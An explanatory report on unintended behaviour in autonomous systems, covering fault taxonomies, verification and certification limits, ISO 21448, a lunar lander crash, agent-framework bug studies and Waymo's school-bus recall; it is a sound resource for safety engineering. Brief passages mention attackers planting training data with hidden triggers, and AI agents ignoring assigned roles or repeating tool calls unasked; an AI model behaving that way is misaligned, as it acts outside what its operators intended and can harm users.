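# Unintended behaviour in highly adaptable autonomous systems: types of fault and the limits of verification

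## What unintended behaviour is, and what verification and certification mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. Driverless cars and uncrewed aircraft are autonomous systems. So are AI agents, which are programs that are built on a language model and act through software tools such as a web browser. Unintended behaviour is anything such a system does that its designers or operators did not intend, whether or not it breaks a written requirement.

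To catch unwanted behaviour before a machine goes into service, engineers write down what it must and must not do and collect evidence that it complies. An authority then reviews the evidence and decides whether people may use the machine. This process becomes harder as systems become more adaptable, because every extra way of responding adds cases to check. In 2010 the chief scientist of the US Air Force concluded that this difficulty was holding autonomous systems back more than any lack of technology.

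### Autonomy and adaptability

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, describes autonomy in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) as the result of delegating a decision within set boundaries. It distinguishes this from automation, in which a system follows rules that permit no deviation, as a car park barrier does when it lifts for a valid ticket. An autonomous system can put together different courses of action and choose among them, using what it has recorded about the world, itself and the situation.

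A driverless car that comes up behind a parked van must decide whether to wait or pull round it, although nobody wrote a rule for that van on that street. An uncrewed aircraft sent to photograph a valley may find its route covered by cloud and plot another. An AI agent told to book a trip chooses which sites to search and what to do if a payment page will not load. The Defense Science Board called autonomy that operates only in software, like the agent's, "autonomy at rest", and autonomy in vehicles and robots "autonomy in motion". The Board also acknowledged that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so autonomy is a matter of degree.

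Adaptability is the capacity of a system to change its behaviour in response to inputs, experience or updates. The car might leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead when its sensors detect rain. The aircraft's control software might revise its estimate of how the craft handles after ice forms on a wing. The agent might behave differently after its developer replaces the underlying language model. Some adaptation is deterministic, so the same inputs and history always give the same response. Some is stochastic, so chance can make two runs from an identical start end differently. A tester therefore learns less from one correct run of a stochastic system than from one correct run of a deterministic system.

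### Fault, error and failure

In the engineering of dependable computers, a fault can cause an error, which can cause a failure, though everyday speech treats the three words as synonyms. The usual reference for the definitions is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004). A failure is the visible event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error, so described because finding the fault behind an accident takes judgement and investigators can disagree about it.

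The chain can stop partway, for example if a backup catches the error or the program overwrites the wrong number before anything uses it. It can also continue from one system into the next, because the failure of a component is a fault for whatever depends on that component. A fault may also produce no error for years. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. It becomes active when some input or condition, called the activation pattern, triggers it.

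A crash on the Moon in 2023 shows every link in the chain. The Japanese company ispace was landing its Hakuto-R M1 craft, whose onboard computer used two altitude figures. One was an estimate from an inertial measurement unit, which tracks a craft's own motion, and the other was a measurement from a laser rangefinder. As SpaceNews reported, the two had converged as planned. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, a cliff about three kilometres high, and the measured altitude jumped by that amount. According to ispace (2023), a software filter rejected any measurement too far from the estimate. Although the rangefinder was working correctly, the filter classed the jump as a sensor malfunction and excluded the rangefinder's readings from then on, and the lander crashed.

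The fault was an assumption built into the filter that a large jump in altitude could only mean a broken instrument. It lay dormant through the simulated landings and the early phases of the real one. The crater rim activated it, the error was a false altitude in the computer, and the failure was the crash. Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was a deliberate choice "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure." If the rangefinder had really broken, the same code might have saved the mission. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise deliberate faults of this sort as faults only after a failure.

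They also observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive". Such faults become active only under a rare combination of internal state and outside request, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. The lander's filter was a simple hand-written rule with one obvious trigger. A highly adaptable system has many more internal states that could help activate a fault, so a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence that it has no faults.

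### Specification, verification, validation and certification

A specification is the written statement of what a system must and must not do. Two easily confused checks, verification and validation, refer to it. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *verification* entry follows an international quality standard and defines the term as confirmation by objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled." The *validation* entry instead refers to the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". SEBoK, a shared reference work for systems engineers, has shorter definitions. Verification checks whether "the system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*), and validation checks whether "the right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*).

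The terms are not always used this way. NIST also lists a definition of validation that concerns whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is verification by the first definition. Many engineers write "V&V" without saying which they mean. Here, verification means a check against the specification, and validation means a check that both the specification and the system meet the actual need.

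The lunar lander illustrates the gap between them. If the requirement was that the software should discard implausible altitude readings, so that a broken sensor could not mislead it, then the filter met the requirement and would have passed a test that fed it wild readings. But the lander had to land in a crater with a high rim, and the requirement was wrong for that. ispace traced part of the trouble to a decision in February 2021 to change the landing site. In a statement quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error*, the company acknowledged that the change had affected the verification and validation plan. Engineers ran numerous simulated landings, but the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the route, so more runs of the same simulation would not have helped.

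Avižienis and colleagues cover this case in their definitions by measuring failure against what the system is for, which its written specification may not capture. A service can comply fully with its specification and still be unacceptable, in which case the fault is in the specification. They accept that failures "can be subjective and disputable", because someone has to judge what the system was for.

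Unintended behaviour is a wider category than failure, because some of it is welcome. *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board*, by Heather Wojton and Daniel Porter (2020) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit, includes a short table of lessons from past cases. The table lists two moments from one match between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game was unexpected and good. The table uses the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, as an example of what can happen in parts of the game that training left unexplored. A tester therefore cannot tell from surprise alone whether something has gone wrong.

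Certification is a formal decision by an authority that people may use a system under stated conditions. It relies on verification and validation but goes further than either, because the authority must also decide about situations that nobody has tested. The central point of Wojton and Porter's briefing is that testers evaluate and certify a system by inferring how it will perform in those situations. Their running example is a vehicle that must stay on a road. Suppose testers vary the visual contrast of the road edge and find that the vehicle avoids high-contrast edges more reliably. They may infer that contrast drives the behaviour. But if the vehicle is responding to a rise in the ground, and the high-contrast edges in the test happened to be raised, the inference will fail when the vehicle meets a flat high-contrast edge, even though every test result was correct. Wojton and Porter argue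 that engineers who cannot see what drives a system's decisions have no sound basis for such inferences.

### "Near-infinite-state" systems and "certifiable trust"

The current vocabulary for the problem comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a vision for two decades of military research that Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, presented after a nine-month study. Dahm wanted far more autonomy, partly for speed and partly because personnel costs were taking up a growing share of the budget. He favoured "flexible autonomy", in which a user sets how much control the machine may take, from almost none to nearly all. He judged that methods already existed for building systems much more autonomous than those in service, but the Air Force had no adequate way to check them. There were so many possible input states that testers could cover only "an insignificantly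 small fraction", so he concluded that authorities could certify such systems only for comparatively trivial uses.

He called these machines "near-infinite state systems", a loose term for systems whose possible states are finite in number but too many to list in practice. A digital system has a finite number of internal states because its memory holds a fixed number of bits and each sensor reports to a fixed number of digits. With unlimited time, an engineer could list them all. But adding a sensor with a hundred possible readings can multiply the number of states by a hundred, and the full state space also includes the condition of the surroundings. Dahm concluded in a talk that August that engineers could not verify and validate such a system "the way we have historically done" (Mayer, 2010, *Chief Scientist describes future technology*).

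The number of possible inputs is only part of the difficulty. A pocket calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers faces about 10<sup>20</sup> possible pairs, and no manufacturer tests them all. Engineers can read the multiplication procedure and see that it handles all the pairs in the same way, so a few well-chosen tests can stand for the rest. They can't rely on this with a highly adaptable system. When its response depends on a combination of many sensor readings and on what it has learned so far, two situations that look alike to a tester may produce different actions.

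Dahm's other lasting phrase was "certifiable trust". He called methods for establishing it the "single greatest technical barrier" to wider autonomy in the near to middle term. Trust has at least two meanings in this literature. Wojton and Porter, who study operators, define it as a belief that someone or something will help you reach your goals when you are vulnerable or uncertain. Avižienis and colleagues define it as accepted dependence, and say the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. On either definition, people can trust a machine that does not deserve it. Certifiable trust must also rest on grounds strong enough for an authority to act on.

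Dahm also warned that building a highly autonomous system is easy compared with verifying one, so an adversary who skipped verification could field more capable machines sooner. That is a fair reason to invest in better verification methods, but not to relax the requirement. As Dahm noted, errors in development go undetected without such methods, and an adversary who skips the checks has to operate with those errors.

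He expected that the underlying theory might take "the larger part of a decade or more" to work out. He also set researchers a challenge to meet by 2017. They were to demonstrate software that could take over some or all of the decisions in a simulated air operations centre, including battle management and logistics. They were also to develop general methods for stating how much confidence a system deserved across its state space, and compare the predicted levels of trust with what happened in the demonstration.

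Two years after that date, the Air Force was still asking for help with the same problem in the terms of reference for the USAF Scientific Advisory Board's *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study by the service's panel of outside experts. The Board repeated Dahm's vocabulary, described the existing ability to prevent unintended behaviour as "limited", and cited failures in commercial systems, including self-driving cars and airport luggage handling. It went further than Dahm in writing that the range of actual behaviour in a near-infinite-state system can be "unknowable", and that the intended range of performance "may be imprecise". The imprecision is the more troubling problem for verification, which compares behaviour with a specification. If the intended performance is vague, engineers have nothing exact to compare behaviour with, however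 many tests they run. An adversary can make matters worse by planting misleading data in the inputs or attacking the decision process directly.

The terms of reference contain questions but no findings. The USAF Scientific Advisory Board asked for a survey of past cases, a review of theories for assessing logic errors in very large software systems, and an assessment of protections "beyond simple run-time limiters", which are devices that only cut a system off when it reaches a preset bound. It also asked the study to define the major classes of unintended behaviour and trace each to its origins in software design, operating environment or system use, taking account of the system's degree of autonomy. The briefing was scheduled for July 2020 and the published report for that December.

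## How faults in autonomous systems are classified

The 2004 paper that supplied the definitions of fault, error and failure also contains a detailed scheme for classifying faults. Avižienis and colleagues meant the scheme to cover everything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with human operators. It replaced a smaller scheme that Laprie published in the 1990s, which had five viewpoints and 17 classes, according to *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016). The 2004 scheme has eight viewpoints and 31 classes. It works well for conventional computers but less well for machines that learn from data or work from vague requirements.

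Other documents use the same three terms in a different order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that their meanings vary across standards, and adopts an international vocabulary in which an error may be a human action and a fault is its manifestation in software. In that vocabulary, a programmer's mistake is an error that leads to a fault, whereas in this report a fault leads to an error.

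### Eight viewpoints

Each viewpoint divides faults into two classes. *Dependability and its Threats*, a conference talk on the taxonomy by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, sets out all eight pairs.

In an invented example, a surveyor employed by a warehouse robot's manufacturer draws a digital map of the building before the robot goes into service. The surveyor mistakenly labels the strip in front of a fire exit "free floor" instead of "keep clear". Some weeks later, the robot finishes a delivery, searches its map for free floor and parks across the exit.

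| Viewpoint | Question | Possible answers | The robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | When did the fault arise? | Development or operational | Development: the surveyor drew the map before handover |
| System boundaries | Is the fault inside the system or outside it? | Internal or external | Internal: the map is in the robot's memory |
| Phenomenological cause | Did people play a part? | Natural or human-made | Human-made |
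| Dimension | Does the fault lie in hardware or software? | Hardware or software | Software, if that includes stored data |
| Objective | Did anyone mean to do harm? | Malicious or non-malicious | Non-malicious |
| Intent | Was it a mistake or a bad decision? | Non-deliberate or deliberate | Non-deliberate: the surveyor meant to pick the other label |
| Capability | Did the person have the competence for the job? | Accidental or incompetence | Accidental: a trained surveyor slipped |
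| Persistence | Does the fault last? | Permanent or transient | Permanent: the label stays until someone corrects it |

In the taxonomy, a mistake is an action that the person did not intend and was not aware of. A bad decision is an intended action that was wrong, often because of a trade-off over cost or performance. If the surveyor had left the strip as free floor to give the robots more parking space, the fault would be deliberate but not malicious.

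Avižienis and colleagues added capability to the classification in 2004 because they thought a complete taxonomy should not leave out the harm done by people who lack the skill for their work. They apply it to organisations as well as individuals, and cite a failed replacement for the US air traffic control system that wasted $1.5 billion. Deciding whether a fault resulted from a lack of skill may take a board of inquiry or a court.

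### From 256 combinations to 31

Eight questions with two answers each give 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, combinations, most of which make no sense. For example, half of them describe natural faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, but the questions about objective, intent and competence do not apply to natural faults. Dropping those three questions reduces the 128 natural combinations to 16. Natural faults affect only hardware, which halves the number to eight. The taxonomy also treats every development fault as internal and permanent, so the only natural development fault is the production defect. The other four natural classes are internal deterioration and outside interference during operation, each of which can be permanent or transient.

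Similar reasoning leaves six classes of malicious fault, since questions about mistakes and competence do not apply to someone who means harm. The other 20 classes are non-malicious human-made faults. Avižienis and colleagues call the 31 classes "likely combinations" and acknowledge that people may identify more.

They also sort the classes into three overlapping groups. Development faults are those that arise while people are building the system, physical faults are those that affect hardware, and interaction faults are those that come from outside the system during use, whether from an operator, an intruder or the weather. A badly made chip is both a development fault and a physical fault, and a power surge that burns out a circuit is both a physical fault and an interaction fault. The fault in the robot's map is only a development fault.

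An interaction fault usually causes harm only when the system also has an internal fault that allows it. Avižienis and colleagues call this internal fault a vulnerability, such as missing shielding that lets radiation reach a memory chip. Many incidents therefore have at least two faults, and investigators who report a single origin have chosen between them. According to the conference talk, human-made interaction faults accounted for 40 to 50% of failures from non-malicious causes in large controlled systems such as airliners and telephone networks, but analysts could often trace these faults back to development faults.

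The class of the robot's fault also depends on facts that nobody could learn by watching the robot. Suppose the map was correct at handover and a shift manager later used a tablet to change the label. The robot would park in the same place, but the fault would be operational and external. Avižienis and colleagues call this a configuration fault, a wrong setting that someone enters during use. If a saboteur changed the label, the fault would be malicious. The remedies differ too. A better survey procedure would address the original slip, training or a confirmation screen would address the manager's error, and access controls would address the sabotage.

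### Where the scheme strains

In the incident so far, somebody chose the wrong label. Now suppose that the map format has only two labels, "free" and "occupied". The strip in front of the fire exit has nothing on it, so "free" is accurate. The search for a parking place works as its programmers intended, the code contains no errors, and the specification requires the robot to park on free floor but does not mention exits.

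The taxonomy can still classify this case as an omission fault, which is human-made and arises during development, because the specification left out something necessary. But an engineer can identify the omission only by knowing what the specification should have contained, and often nobody knows that until the robot has blocked the door. Questions about intent and capability are also hard to answer when whoever wrote the requirements never thought about exits.

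Such cases are common in autonomous systems. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022), which uses the 2004 taxonomy, acknowledges that it can be impossible to determine exactly what correct behaviour is for a complex robot. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), explains that requirements tend to be vague or ambiguous because people want these systems for uncertain environments. A report on AI by the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, found a "general lack of specification of expected behaviour" in current applications, which made hazard analysis very difficult. If the specification doesn't cover most situations, almost anything the system does that people dislike can be called a "specification fault".

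Learned components cause a different problem. Suppose the robot learned where to park from ten thousand recorded stops by human forklift drivers, instead of following a parking rule. Every recorded stop was sensible, but hardly any were near a fire exit, so the robot never learned to keep exits clear. The fault is a gap in the collection as a whole. Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements, and points out that an algorithm will not display a behaviour that its data does not display.

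*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) extends the older definitions by listing data quality as a source of faults, alongside flawed algorithms and model design. This lets an engineer name the cause but not locate it. Avižienis and colleagues define a single fault as the result of one adverse physical event or one harmful human action, and the missing stops do not fit that definition. An engineer could count them as thousands of tiny omissions, but none of these alone would have caused the blocked exit. Repair is also harder, because a programmer who finds a wrong line of code can rewrite it, whereas Dstl warns that when a learned algorithm fails a test, it can be difficult to know how to change it.

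### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Carmakers have the same difficulty, because a car can cause a crash while every part of it works as designed. Their standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions, ISO 26262, assumes that the intended function is safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) therefore published a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

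Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is a cruise control whose specified following distance is incomplete, so the car gets too close to the vehicle in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either can go unnoticed until a triggering condition, a specific condition of the driving scenario, activates it. In another of ISO's examples, a car's automatic emergency braking system mistakes a highway sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is the perception system's low accuracy.

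ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but its terms fit the robot with the two-label map. The functional insufficiency is a specification that leaves out exits. The triggering condition might be a delivery that ends near the exit when the usual parking bays are full. The hazardous behaviour is stopping across the door. ISO distinguishes this behaviour from harm. Harm also requires a scenario in which the hazard matters, such as a fire, and people who cannot regain control in time, perhaps because nobody on shift can move the robot.

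A functional insufficiency and the conditions that trigger it resemble a dormant fault and its activation pattern. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults in the design rather than random breakdowns. The concept of functional insufficiency lets engineers start work without first finding a broken part or a careless person. They can search for conditions under which a correctly built system behaves dangerously, then redesign it or restrict where people may use it.

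Applying these terms still requires judgement. A shortcoming counts as an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines "hazardous behaviour", although ISO 21448 uses the phrase throughout. Engineers must therefore decide for themselves, for example, what following distance is hazardous.

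ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

- Area 1 contains known scenarios that are not hazardous.
- Area 2 contains known scenarios that are hazardous.
- Area 3 contains unknown scenarios that are hazardous.
- Area 4 contains unknown scenarios that are not hazardous.

The robot's delivery near the full bays is in Area 3 as long as no one has thought about fire exits. The scenario moves to Area 2 when a safety inspector notices the problem, and to Area 1 if the manufacturer adds a "keep clear" label and checks that it works. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim of SOTIF work as making the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible.

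A small Area 3 can still be unsafe. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios and not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm could be. Removing a hundred rare scenarios that would dent a bumper may improve safety less than removing one common scenario that could kill a pedestrian. Engineers also cannot count the scenarios in Area 3 directly, because a scenario leaves the area as soon as someone describes it. Under ISO 21448, they therefore evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

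### Faults between components

A fault can also lie in the way two components fit together. Suppose the robot's camera software reports a patch of floor as "clear" when there is no object on it, and the parking software treats "clear" as meaning that the robot may stop there. Each program meets its own specification and would pass its own tests, but the robot stops in front of the exit and blocks it.

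Allsopp, Calford and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring the Integration of Autonomy*, created a taxonomy of faults that arise when engineers integrate AI-based components into autonomous systems. They saw limited guidance on joining such components to existing systems or to one another. They want each category to help the user find ways to mitigate the fault, whereas Avižienis and colleagues (2004) classify a fault mainly by its history. Allsopp and colleagues present theirs as a working taxonomy that needs further development.

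Whole systems can clash in the same way. Two autonomous systems may each work well alone and fail only when they interact. Dstl asks which of the two should be changed, and concludes that there is no good answer yet. Behaviour that emerges from such interactions is hard to attribute to any one designer.

### How the level of autonomy changes the picture

ISO 21448 uses a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car drives itself anywhere. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the car also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car handles emergencies itself, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for.

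At higher levels of driving automation, there are fewer people who might catch an error. ISO describes a Level 2 car with a camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs only if the car follows a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and the camera fails to detect the inattention. At higher levels, fewer failures are needed to cause harm. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) identifies Level 3 as a point at which perception is clearly safety-critical, because drivers may turn to other activities and a car that misreads the lane markings could stray from its lane.

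The level of automation can also change the class of a fault. A driver who falls asleep in a Level 2 car is misusing it. ISO calls this indirect misuse because it makes the car's hazardous behaviour harder to control but does not cause that behaviour. Sleeping in a Level 4 car is ordinary use while the car is within its domain, so if the car hits something, investigators have to look for the cause in the design or the surroundings.

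More autonomy also means that the machine must choose its own safe state when something goes wrong. Stopping is the usual choice, but it can be hazardous, as it is for the warehouse robot. Dstl gives the example of a vehicle that can stop safely in a parking space but not on a level crossing.

A system's level of autonomy alone does not show how adaptable it is or how difficult its surroundings are. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes London's Docklands Light Railway as an autonomous system with a good safety record, and attributes much of this to a controlled environment, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals manage the trains. A self-driving car on open streets has neither advantage.

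The table below groups unintended behaviour by origin. Severity follows Avižienis and colleagues' distinction between minor failures, whose harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic failures, whose harm is vastly greater.

| Origin | Mechanism | How it shows itself | How severe it can be | Effect of greater autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software design and training | A wrong rule, a missing requirement, a mismatch between components, or training data that lacks the needed behaviour | The same wrong response whenever the trigger recurs, often with no warning signal | Minor to catastrophic; every copy of the software may have the same fault | More decisions depend on the software, and fewer people check them before they take effect |
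| Operating environment | Weather, terrain, objects or interference expose a limit of the sensors or the design | Missed or imaginary obstacles; braking that is absent, too weak or too hard | Minor to catastrophic, depending on speed and on who is nearby | The system must recognise its own limit and reach a safe state without help |
| Use and interaction | A wrong setting, use outside the intended conditions, lapsed supervision, or a clash with another system | Confusion about who is in control; systems that work alone and fail together | Often minor while someone can intervene; catastrophic if nobody does so in time | Operators have fewer chances to err, but also fewer to correct; more of the burden falls on designers |
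| Deliberate attack | Someone plants training data, alters inputs or exploits a vulnerability | Normal behaviour until the attacker's trigger appears, or a wrong response to an input that looks ordinary | Up to catastrophic; the attacker can choose the time and place | An attacker who controls a decision also controls the action that follows |

The four origins can combine in one incident, such as when fog impairs a weak sensor in a car whose driver has stopped paying attention. ISO 21448 does not cover attacks, which fall under a separate standard on vehicle cybersecurity, so a team that follows only one standard may miss an incident caused by an attack and a functional insufficiency together.

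### Faults that nobody has imagined

A taxonomy can help engineers decide where to look for faults, but it can't include faults that nobody has thought of. A category may be empty because no such fault exists or because nobody has found one.

Unintended behaviours are easier to list than their causes, at least for a simple action. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing automated driving, starts from the intended behaviour of braking for a stationary vehicle and identifies deviations such as no braking, too little braking, too much braking and unintended acceleration. Braking can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but the circumstances that could cause it to go wrong are unlimited. The possible actions of an AI agent that can write to anyone and use any website are also unlimited.

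In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins describes two structured methods that safety engineers commonly use to find hazards in autonomous driving. In HAZOP, which began in the chemical industry, analysts combine each function of a system with guidewords such as "more than intended" or "not requested" and ask what would happen. One analysis of an automated lane-centring system applied seven guidewords to each of 24 functions and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. In STPA, analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, then look for control actions that would be unsafe if given wrongly, late or not at all. An STPA analysis of the same lane-centring system identified more than 1,000 causal factors.

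The two totals count different things, so the larger one does not prove that STPA is the better method. Both methods also depend on the people who use them. Hawkins reports that the last step of STPA, working out how an unsafe action could happen, relies heavily on engineering knowledge and experience, and that no systematic method exists for it. The guideword "not requested" might prompt an analyst to consider a robot that stops where nobody asked it to, but the analyst would still have to realise that the robot could block a fire exit before recording this as a hazard.

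## Faults that begin in software design and training

Engineers find the simplest software faults by comparing what a program does with what its specification requires. This comparison is less useful when the specification has a gap or contains conflicting instructions. It may be useless when a component has learned its goal from a scoring system, because nobody has written that goal down.

### Coding errors

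A coding error is a mistake in implementing a correct requirement. Suppose a delivery robot must stop two metres from a person and a programmer types 0.2 instead of 2. Because the requirement is clear, testers can see that the robot stops too late, trace the wrong number and correct it.

Some of the early evidence on coding errors in autonomous systems comes from driverless cars. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia et al., 2020) examined 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and grouped them under 13 root causes.

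*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of AI agents. The researchers collected 13,602 bug records from 40 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each record was either a closed issue, which is a problem report that the developers have dealt with, or a merged pull request, which is a change that they have accepted into the code. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 385 faults and sorted them into 34 types.

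Mismatched data schemas caused 28.0% of the 361 faults in the study's tally of root causes, more than any other cause. A schema describes the form that data must take. A language model produces loosely structured text, but the program that receives it may need a date in one field and a whole number in another. If the model writes "next Tuesday" in the date field, the program may stop or misread the entry. Mismatches also occur between pieces of ordinary code. In the Haystack framework, one function returned nothing where the next component expected a set of values, and the program crashed.

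Dependency drift came next, at 21.9%. An agent relies on outside software libraries, and when their developers change them, the agent's own code can stop working even if it was correct when written. Shah and colleagues conclude that failures often begin where separately changing parts have to remain compatible.

Most of these faults were easy to notice, because they stopped the program, prevented its installation or produced an error message. Of the 352 faults classified by symptom in the study, only 24 (6.8%) appeared as odd behaviour by an agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role. The odd behaviour was also harder to explain. Dependency drift caused 26 of the 28 installation errors, whereas the most common cause of odd behaviour, the difficulty of keeping track of an agent's internal state, accounted for only 12 of the 24 cases.

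An ordinary coding error can make an agent do something nobody wanted. In the Agno framework, a mismatch with how a model provider streamed its responses made agents run the same tool more than once. Repeating a bank transfer would be much worse than repeating a web search, which wastes only a little money.

A sample of repaired bugs leaves out every fault that nobody noticed, reported or fixed. Shah and colleagues had good reason to use closed issues and merged changes, since a repair shows where the fault was. But they also removed reports that nobody could reproduce, and the "elusive" faults that Avižienis and colleagues describe are the ones that engineers struggle to reproduce. When an agent does the wrong thing without showing an error, the user has to notice the mistake before anyone can report it. If the fault is in the language model, the developers of an agent framework may have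 no code of their own to repair.

The percentages therefore describe what developers fix, not how often agents misbehave or how much harm results, because a typing error in a manual and a lost database each count as one fault. Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8% of respondents said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Some asked for more on coordination between agents and on "semantic failures", which usually means output with the right form but the wrong meaning.

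### Missing and wrong requirements

The Hakuto-R M1 lander had a wrong requirement and the warehouse robot had a missing one, so a check of their code against the specification would have found no errors. A mathematical proof has the same weakness, since it can show only that a system meets its written requirements.

Engineers can write a complete requirement for some tasks. A program that sorts a list of numbers is correct if its output contains the same numbers as the input and no number is smaller than the one before it. Those two conditions cover every possible list. No such conditions exist for an open-ended task such as "drive considerately".

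Suppose a team starts with one small part of that task and writes "do not hold up a bus". To apply the rule, the car's software must infer whether the bus driver wants to move, which no sensor can measure directly. The rule also needs exceptions, because the car should hold up the bus if a child is crossing between them or a police officer has told traffic to wait. The officer may then wave the car through, which is an exception to the exception. The team can add a clause for each case it thinks of, but other cases will keep arising. Human drivers handle most of them using general knowledge of what other people want, which nobody has ever fully written down.

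People also disagree about what is considerate. A driver who leaves a long gap helps a car that is trying to merge but delays the cars behind. The team could replace "considerate" with measurable quantities, such as the length of the gap, the force of braking and how long the car blocks somebody else. Testers could then give a clear pass or fail. But a car might stay within all three limits and still creep towards pedestrians at a crossing to hurry them along. The vague requirement covers that behaviour, although it gives testers no clear pass mark.

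### Features that conflict

Two requirements that are each sensible can produce dangerous behaviour together. This happened when Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past stopped school buses.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Under Texas law, for example, drivers approaching a bus showing these signals must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars were supposed to do this. They also had features to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", a group that included public buses and school buses.

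In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The company had to explain the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, and its explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault worked in four steps:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. While the car was yielding, its software predicted what the bus and other road users intended to do.
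3. From these predictions, the software determined that the car might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The software already had features for priority vehicles, but according to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. In the 2004 taxonomy's terms, the software had a dormant fault because it did not reliably rank staying still for a school bus above making way for other vehicles, and the new predictions activated that fault.

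The same conflict could arise even when the prediction is correct. If a city bus is waiting behind a Waymo car that has stopped for a school bus, the car really is in the city bus's way, but the law still requires the car to stay where it is. Waymo's remedy changed the ranking so that the software would no longer put making way above remaining stationary for a school bus.

Testing each feature separately would not reveal a fault of this kind. A system with 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. The school-bus fault involved at least three parts of the software: the behaviour of stopping for the bus, the features for priority vehicles and the new prediction method. A test of the first two together could have passed with the old predictions and failed with the new ones. The engineers who changed the prediction method would have needed a reason to repeat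 that test.

Waymo discovered the fault from its cars' behaviour on the road. On 22 September 2025, one slowed to five miles per hour for a school bus, then carried on while the stop arm was still out. The company's monitoring recorded the event, and in October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of similar events. By then NHTSA was also investigating, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

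On 30 October a safety committee at Waymo decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule. The company validated it and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, and it wrote in a letter quoted by GovTech that Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working as intended". It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

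Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the suspension, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The company believed that the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The district, however, had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. The month alone does not show whether the update failed, because installation continued until the 17th and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

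The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

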